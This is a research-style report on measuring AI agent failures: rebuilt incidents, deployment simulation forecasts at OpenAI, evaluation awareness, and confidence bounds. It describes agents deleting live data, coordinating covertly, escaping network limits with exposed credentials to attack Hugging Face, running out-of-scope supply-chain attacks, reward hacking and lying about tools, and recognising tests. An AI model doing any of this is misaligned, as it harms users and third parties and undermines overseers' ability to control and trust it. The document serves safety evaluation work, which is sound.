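### Independent rebuilds

Two teams could build different tests from the same incident report. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing replications, most of which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had built. Ten of the 11 new versions eventually passed their checks. When the hazard was present, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 runs of the new versions and 11 of 33 runs of the old ones. It caused no harm in either set of controls.

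The overall rates are therefore very close, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases, about as often as two coin tosses would agree. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because each version had only about three runs with the hazard. If the true harm rate is 40%, two identical tests with three runs each will agree only 66% of the time on whether any harm occurs. But identical tests would nearly always agree on incidents that recur almost every time or never. GPT-5.6-luna's repeated runs suggest that such incidents are common, so the builder's choices probably matter too.

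So an average over many replications may be fairly stable even though the result for one incident is not. A developer who wants a baseline for a particular failure, such as the deletion of live data, should build several versions of the test and run each many times.

### Testing a safeguard on rebuilt incidents

Once a rebuilt incident reliably produces harm, researchers can add a safeguard and measure its effect. Wang and colleagues tested several changes on replications in which a model had caused harm in at least two of its three main runs. Without any changes, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs.

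The most effective change to the agents' information was a warning, placed after each tool output, that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would drop the production database. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the other models in at most 62%. Harm rates remained at 58% to 82% when the warning gave only the fact, and at 67% to 80% when the user's message repeated the relevant rule.

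Replications chosen for their high harm rates may show less harm when rerun because of regression to the mean. To control for this, Wang and colleagues used a placebo, a neutral note of the same length as the warning. Harm stayed between 83% and 98% with the neutral note, so neither the selection nor the extra text explains the benefit of the warning.

Whoever wrote the warnings already knew what was about to go wrong. A safeguard in production would first have to recognise the hazard, and the experiment didn't test whether it could.

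A safeguard can also prevent harm by stopping the agent from completing its task. When a simulated user had to confirm each action, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 27 runs but completed the task in only 7 (26%). Without a defence, it completed the task in 94 of 234 runs (40%). The two figures come from different sets of replications, and the other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence. Developers should therefore record completed tasks as well as harm, both with and without the safeguard.

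### The Hugging Face incident

Rebuilding the Replit deletion requires one agent and one database. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the agents had received impossible tasks.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the events from the companies' reports. Agents began using an internal package server as a message board in May and set up another one after OpenAI rebuilt the server. They also got around the limits on internet access and used exposed credentials and security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. The outcome therefore depended on a chain of weaknesses in both companies' infrastructure, which an offline test cannot recreate.

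Wang and colleagues instead tested only the first step, in which agents start to coordinate on a channel nobody assigned them. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half of the agents could not finish their task because another agent had received their decryption key by mistake. The configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade its use. In the matched control, that line of the file listed a read-only copy of a server instead, but the board was still running.

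Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request on the board, the first after 62 seconds. None of the 70 agents in the control posted anything. The published p-value of 0.0003 assumes that the agents acted independently, but all 35 agents without a key read each other's posts, so one early request could have prompted several more. The evidence is therefore closer to a comparison of two groups than to a comparison of 70 independent agents with 70 others.

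In another version, the prompt forbade messages to other workers, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway, compared with 11 of 35 in the version without the rule. This difference doesn't show that the rule backfired, because the version with the rule also had more agents and an extra sentence about scoring. The reports of the original incident do not contain that sentence.

The agents coordinated only partially. Across the different versions, none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, so none shared a key. The agents also never had a chance to leave their containers or attack anyone. The experiment makes it plausible that a visible shared channel helped start the incident, but it does not estimate how often such coordination leads to an attack.

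### The UK institute's simulated attacks

On 28 September 2026, AISI published tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assigned scope. The tests drew on several recent incidents, including AISI's own in July (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*), but they did not rebuild the July incident.

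A language model wrote 100 new scenarios, each with a difficult hacking task on a simulated network. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so nothing reached a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with the model's cyber safeguards off.

Souly and colleagues looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds for these scenarios, because some runs reached their limit while the model was still preparing. They also ran GPT-5.5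 on only a subset of the scenarios.

Souly and colleagues used a matched comparison to test a suspected cause of the July incident. According to OpenAI's account of the July runs, AISI thinks the lack of explicit instructions on internet use may have contributed. For ten scenarios, the researchers added one line to the prompt: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Unclear scope therefore seems to matter a lot, at least for Astra in a simulation. The researchers had chosen these ten scenarios because they provoked the most misconduct in early tests, so the 52% rate does not apply to all 100 scenarios.

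Astra's rate also depends on how the test handled questions. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A human supervisor might have refused. Souly and colleagues also believe that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have driven some of the attacks.

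OpenAI reached an apparently opposite conclusion in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. It found that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Both findings can be true if Astra is more careful on most tasks but more persistent when a hacking task seems impossible.

Järviniemi and colleagues stayed closer to the July incident. They edited the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 had claimed that the project's maintainer was part of the simulation. If this mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 still attacked in every run.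 With only about four additions, it acknowledged more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect, reducing the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Together with Souly and colleagues' result, this suggests that explicit limits prevent more of these attacks than background information does, although neither study found that limits prevent all of them. Other models behaved similarly to Mythos 5. Six of the seven tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

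### Why passing a suite of past incidents is not enough

A collection of rebuilt incidents can serve as a test suite for new models. If a new model makes a mistake that earlier models avoided, Wang and colleagues call it a regression. Running their suite once costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model, so a developer could afford to run it before every release.

The results are still conditional failure rates, because every run in the incident condition contains a hazard. Converting them into a deployment rate requires data on how often each hazard occurs in production runs, which a suite cannot supply.

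The average over a suite also doesn't give the failure rate among all production runs that meet one of the suite's hazards. ROGUE-AI's selection rule takes one or two incidents from each class, although the largest class contains 27 incidents and 14 classes contain only one. Suppose an agent always fails one of ten rebuilt incidents and never fails the other nine, so its average failure rate is 10%. Among production runs that meet any of the ten hazards, the agent will fail in 60% if the dangerous hazard accounts for 60% of those runs, but in only 1% if it accounts for 1%.

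Missing results can also distort comparisons between models. When Wang and colleagues tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, its maker's safety filter returned empty replies in the incident condition of 30 replications, and a setup error ruled out 15 more. On the remaining 63, the model caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same tests. The 12% can't be fairly compared with the earlier models' results on all 108 replications, because the missing 45 may have been easier or harder than the rest. If a company uses the same filter in production, leaving out the blocked runs may also make its whole system look more dangerous than it is.

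A model could also pass because it recognises a famous case. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication and asked them to identify the incident. They identified it in only 12 of the 108 replications, and those 12 produced harm about as often as the others. Recognition probably had little effect on these results, but it could become a problem once developers train on the suite or tune their safeguards to pass it.

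*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether an improvement extends beyond the original case. A matched control removes only the suspected trigger, whereas Huang and colleagues keep the trigger and change the setting, creating what they call sibling tasks. If an agent finishes an analysis but forgets to save the result as a spreadsheet, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. Huang and colleagues attribute an error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three, and to the particular task if it recurs in none.

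To vary the Replit deletion, a developer could replace the executive search with a payroll program or a booking system and still connect the tests to live data. An agent that passes all of these versions has probably learned more than how to handle one demonstration, but the developer would still be testing a hazard that was already reported. According to Help Net Security, AISI said of its own tests that past incidents are valuable for assessing models, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures no earlier model has shown.

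## Estimating how often a failure occurs in ordinary use

Rebuilt incidents alone cannot show how often a failure occurs in deployment. A developer with production logs can estimate that rate directly by sampling ordinary conversations, whether or not they contain a hazard, and having the new model answer them. This method is called *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it at OpenAI on the GPT-5 series. The study compared the method's forecasts with forecasts from a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, so it also tested what data selected for failures can predict.

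### How the simulation works

Suppose someone has asked ChatGPT to plan a trip, received an itinerary and then asked what it would cost. Deployment simulation keeps the conversation up to the question about the cost, discards the old model's answer and has the new model write one. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from the old model's recent production conversations, keeping each conversation up to the sampled message.
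2. Generate the next reply with the new model, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

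Uniform sampling includes uneventful conversations in proportion to how often they occur. This gives the developer a denominator for the failure rate, which an incident baseline lacks.

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model X will show a category of misbehaviour c by having X answer conversations sampled from the deployment of an old model Y. The forecast, r_c(X → Y), is the share of X's replies that show c. The realised rate, r_c(X), is the share measured once X is in use. Both are rates per reply, so they are not directly comparable with a failure rate per run, because a conversation with 20 replies gives the model 20 chances to misbehave.

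The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories, such as harassment, sexual content and lying about tool results, and had another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the replies. They simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several had not noticeably improved the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

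The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts in March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the production results. The main results rely on these revised forecasts. After seeing the outcome, the researchers also corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse.

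OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) published some of the early forecasts. It forecast harassment in 46.6 of every 100,000 replies and predicted a lower rate in production, where other safeguards would stop some of these replies. The researchers later measured 63.4 per 100,000. Their revised forecast of 36.5 was further off than the original, although the revisions improved the forecasts on average. The system card and the later study may not have measured harassment in exactly the same way.

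### What prompts chosen for past failures can predict

OpenAI regularly tests new models on Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that previously led models to misbehave. The prompts were selected much like the entries in an incident catalogue, but OpenAI has the conversations themselves and can run any model on them. OpenAI warns in the system card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic.

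Failure rates on selected prompts can differ greatly from production rates, and the size of the difference varies by category. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 21% of its replies to the harassment prompts, about 330 times its rate in production. The factor was about 150 for hate and 60 for sexual content, so no single correction factor would turn these scores into production rates. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the selected prompts but 11.4 per 100,000 replies in production.

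A developer might still hope that the scores show whether a problem is getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, which gives 27 comparisons:

| Change in the production rate | Comparisons | Simulation predicted the direction | Challenging Prompts predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
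| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

For the larger changes, the selected prompts did little better than chance. But the gap between 12 and 7 comes from five comparisons in only two categories. Three concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the selected prompts, so the predicted change was zero, which counted as wrong each time. The other two concern help with violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the production rate of such help fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, while the failure rate on the selected prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

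In the remaining eight comparisons, both methods were right in seven and wrong in one. If the methods were equally good and the five disagreements were independent, all five would favour the same method about 6% of the time. Disagreements within the same category are probably not independent, so the evidence for the simulation is weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

The selected prompts also exaggerated how uniformly a model had changed. On these prompts, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in all eight categories with any failures, but in production four of the eight failure rates rose and four fell. This is likely because a new model can do worse on the cases where earlier models failed and still do better on the far more common cases where they succeeded. The simulation had a similar problem with GPT-5.2. It forecast lower failure rates in all nine categories, but three rose.

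To compare forecasts of the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues had to convert the scores on Challenging Prompts into production rates. For each category, they fitted the line

log q = α log x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the selected prompts and q is its rate in production. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate the two unknowns, α and β. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories. For non-violent wrongdoing, for example, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation 12.0, and the realised rate was 11.4.

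The overall advantage has a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmatory because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcome. The forecasts registered before release gave a p-value of 0.13.

Prompts chosen because they produced failures can still help improve a model. In an account of its work on long-running agents, OpenAI reports that better results on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. A developer can find and fix a weakness this way without knowing how common it is.

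### Assuming that nothing changes

A developer with production logs can also forecast, with almost no extra work, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this forecast overall. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories, and the p-value for an overall advantage was 0.66.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count:

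score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded and K is the number flagged. A lower score is better. Errors in common categories affect the average much more than errors in rare ones, as some of the GPT-5.4 results show:

| Category, rates per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
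| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which the old model's rate could not have shown. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. Leaving out fabricated facts would have made the average score favour the simulation, while leaving out lying about tools would have made the simulation look much worse.

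Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The simulation's estimate was closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. Dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will change that much.

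Some of the more impressive figures show little about what the simulation adds. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, and the correlation between forecast and realised rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 over all three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

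The simulation is therefore most useful for detecting large changes, which is roughly how OpenAI used it for GPT-5.4. According to the system card, OpenAI would have investigated further if the results in the most safety-relevant categories had become substantially worse.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a habit that appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model does something that training rewards but its developers did not intend.

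Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment, and their automated search found the behaviour. The search could therefore have alerted OpenAI before release. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

The simulation was much less successful at predicting how often the failure would occur with GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

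To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. This allows the error to be split into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is *traffic error*, the effect of changing the source of the conversations while the model and simulated environment stay the same. The second is *environment error*, the effect of using the simulation instead of production while the model and source of conversations stay the same. The two can partly cancel. If the old conversations halve a rate and the simulation raises it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low.

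Environment error caused most of the largest forecasting errors. With a perfect environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used in production. They say they have since corrected this.

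Traffic error was smaller, but the researchers found that misbehaviour rates vary from week to week during a single deployment. In the median category, rates varied more within a deployment than between one model and the next. Changes in what users ask may not fully explain this, because OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during that time. A company that compares one week before a change with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the change. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

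### How easily models recognise tests

Simulated conversations also have the advantage of looking more like real use than most tests do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from production or from a test. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for any reasoning about oversight, such as how someone would grade its answer.

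| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

In each of the six sets of traditional tests, GPT-5.2 identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. It relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the production transcripts it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

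These figures show that a model can recognise tests when asked, not that it notices them while working. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified every reward-hacking test, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. Noticing a test may not change what the model does, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

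A low failure rate is therefore ambiguous if the model could have recognised the test. A matched control only partly solves this. Both versions of a rebuilt incident look equally artificial, so recognition alone should not create a difference between them. But if recognising the test makes the model careful in both, a serious hazard may appear harmless.

The evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

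The near-identical figures for simulated and real traffic come from GPT-5.2 replacing its own replies, so they don't show that a new model would be equally unaware when continuing a conversation that an older model began.

### Agents and simulated tools

Chats are relatively easy to replay because most of what the model needs is in the conversation. An agent also depends on files, databases and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses.

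The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 redid work that GPT-5.4 had done, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions side by side. At first, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. They then gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With all of these, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell the difference. They had revised the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might have found the simulated versions easier to spot.

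OpenAI used the method again before it released Astra. It gave 54,218 internal coding tasks to both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged case, a model extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages without permission. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tasks, tools and monitor, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a new model in simulation with an old one in production.

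The simulation was less convincing this time, however. The judge mistook 42.6% of Astra's sessions for real ones. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The company cautions that the results are more informative about internal use than about use by the general public.

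The widely used agent in the earlier example deletes data in 0.02% of runs, so a faithful simulation of 100,000 production runs should include about 20 deletions. But if the tool simulator responded as though the tests used a temporary database when the real tests used live data, the forecast would be too low no matter how many runs the developer sampled.

### Estimates from public conversations

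Outsiders cannot sample OpenAI's production traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in production.

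Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent production traffic. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, doing so in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is quite good for conversations two to three years old, but if an outsider found a rate of 10 per 100,000, the true rate could still be 4 or 24, or further from 10.

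Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as it did in production, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

For the six categories of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. WildChat would therefore be a poor source for estimating how often coding agents delete databases.

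External researchers usually cannot see a model's chain of thought, and some forms of deception are hard to identify without it. In a study of three models, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the reasoning was hidden from the grader, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in artificial conversations. But the judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

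A ranking gives less information than a rate, and outsiders have no production figures to check their estimates against. OpenAI could calculate the 2.44-fold error only because it had the private data. WildChat also came from users of ChatGPT, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. Developers could help by publishing how well such public data predict their own production rates.

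### What the forecasts can miss

Every rate in the study depends on an automated grader. For rare misbehaviour, even a very low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the true cases:

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Here r is the true rate, s is the share of true cases that the grader catches, and f is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose s is 90% and f is 0.02%. The grader would report a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as 29. If a new model halved the true rate to 5, the measured rate would fall only to 24.5. Comparing the forecast with production would not expose this error, because the same grader produces both numbers. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated, but they warn that models may become harder to grade if their written reasoning reveals less.

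The sample also leaves out a lot of production traffic. The researchers included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API. People may behave differently in temporary chats because they do not want a record of them. If so, the forecasts will be wrong for those chats even if the simulation is otherwise perfect.

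How people use a model also changes after its release. Old conversations cannot include requests for a tool that did not yet exist, and users may trust a more capable model with riskier work. The GPT-5 releases were fairly similar to one another, so the study does not show how well the method would work for a model with a major new ability.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. OpenAI does not expect the method to work for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers can partly compensate by sampling risky conversations more heavily and reweighting the results, but not if the failure depends on something absent from all the old conversations.

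Finally, OpenAI assessed its own models with its own data, categories and graders. Public registration limited the researchers' freedom to change the hypotheses or scoring afterwards, and they reported several results that count against their method. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% and 54% figures but leaves out two of those results, the 21-fold error and the failure to beat the previous model's rates.

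Other developers could repeat the study on their own traffic, but only someone with access to OpenAI's logs could independently check its figures. An auditor with that access could have people regrade a sample of flagged and unflagged replies to estimate how many cases the grader missed and how many of its flags were false alarms.

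## Calculating rates and bounds from incomplete evidence

The team with 20 clean runs has no production logs to replay, but it can still calculate which failure rates its test rules out.

### When nothing fails

If an agent fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

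upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a team sees no failures in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 14%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of 5%, 0.005% or zero. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Doctors know the approximation 3/n as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no disastrous complication in more than 30 cases. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

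Many AI test suites are too small to rule out rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest suite the paper reviews has 2,100.

A developer should also plan for some failures. The widely used agent deletes data in 1 in 5,000 runs, so 15,000 clean runs would support the claim that a safeguard had lowered this rate. But if the safeguard had halved the rate, there would be only a 22% chance of 15,000 clean runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit the developer wants to demonstrate.

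*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published 0% may be a rounded figure that hides a few failures. Developers also differ in what they count as a trial, with some counting every attempt and others counting each task, at which they allow up to 30 attempts. Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts at each of ten hacking tasks and never succeeds. If all 300 attempts are independent, the upper bound on its success rate per attempt is 1%. The upper bound on the share of such tasks it could solve within 30 attempts is 26%.

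A lack of incident reports is much weaker evidence than a lack of failures in a test. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents say they have had no burglary with one where only 10% have answered. If r is the chance that a failure becomes public, zero reports in N runs give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(N × r). For the widely used agent, r is 3%, so a million runs without a report would support a failure rate in deployment below about 0.01%. Treating all million runs as failure-free would give a bound of 0.0003%.

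### Intervals for Anthropic's and AISI's results

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments, if its assumptions hold. Assuming independent runs, the interval is 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 for the 6 failing runs in 141,006 that Anthropic reported in July 2026, and 4.0% to 14.6% for AISI's 10 in 122.

Anthropic's six failing runs came from only three incidents. If each incident is treated as one independent event, the rate is 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2. If incidents involve two failing runs on average, as these three did, the rate of failing runs could be from 0.9 to 12 per 100,000.

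The AISI result is even less certain. If clustering reduces the 122 runs to the equivalent of about 17, as in the earlier example, the interval widens to roughly 0.5% to 31%. AISI also says that the 19 unsanctioned actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so even this interval may be too narrow. The five models with no failures had 44 runs between them, a result compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.6%.

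None of these intervals allows for failures that the reviewers missed, such as the fourth incident that Anthropic found later.

### From a conditional rate to a deployment rate

To turn test results into a deployment rate, a developer can weight each failure rate by the share of production runs it applies to:

deployment rate = h × p + (1 − h) × p₀

As before, h is the share of runs that meet the hazard, and p is the failure rate in those runs. The failure rate in all other runs is p₀.

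Suppose 1% of runs encounter the hazard, and 50 of 1,000 test runs with the hazard fail. The hazard then contributes 1% × 5% = 0.05% to the failure rate in deployment. Suppose the developer also tests 1,000 ordinary runs and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary runs is then 0.3%. Because these runs make up 99% of traffic, they could contribute almost 0.3%, about six times as much as the hazard.

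More tests of the hazard would barely narrow the estimate of the overall failure rate. The 95% interval for 50 failures in 1,000 runs is 3.7% to 6.5%, so the hazard contributes between 0.04% and 0.07%. The developer would need about 6,000 ordinary runs without a failure to lower the bound on the rest of the traffic to 0.05%.

The hazard's frequency is often uncertain too. If the 1% came from finding the hazard in 10 of 1,000 sampled logs, its interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. Even with p fixed at 5%, the contribution could be between 0.02% and 0.09%. For many hazards, nobody has a rough estimate of the frequency. When Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of its incidents with a hacking task that had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Converting either figure into a deployment rate requires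 knowing how often real users set such tasks.

Adding up separate upper bounds makes the total too pessimistic. If the 1,000 ordinary runs consisted of 100 runs of each of ten equally common tasks, each task would have an upper bound of 3%, and so would their weighted sum. Pooling the same 1,000 clean runs gives an upper bound of 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies.

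According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance recommends the rule of three for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. A company divides 3 by the number of patients in its trials instead of dividing the number of reports by the number of users. This can make a side effect that nobody had in the trials look more common than it is. Regulators accept some overestimation so that they don't have to rely on incident reports.

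### Bounds when reports are missing

If some outcomes are unknown, a developer can calculate the failure rate twice, assuming first that none of the unknown runs failed and then that all of them did. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach into a general method. Suppose a developer knows the outcomes of 900 out of 1,000 runs, and 18 of the 900 failed. The failure rate among all 1,000 is then between 1.8% and 11.8%. To give a single figure of 2%, the developer would have to assume that the missing runs failed as often as the others.

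For incident reports, the range is too wide to be useful. Six published deletions in a million runs put the deployment rate between 0.0006% and 100%, because nobody has checked the other runs. To narrow the range, a developer has to assume something about reporting, such as that between 1% and 10% of deletions become public. Under that assumption, there were between 60 and 600 deletions, a rate of 0.006% to 0.06%.

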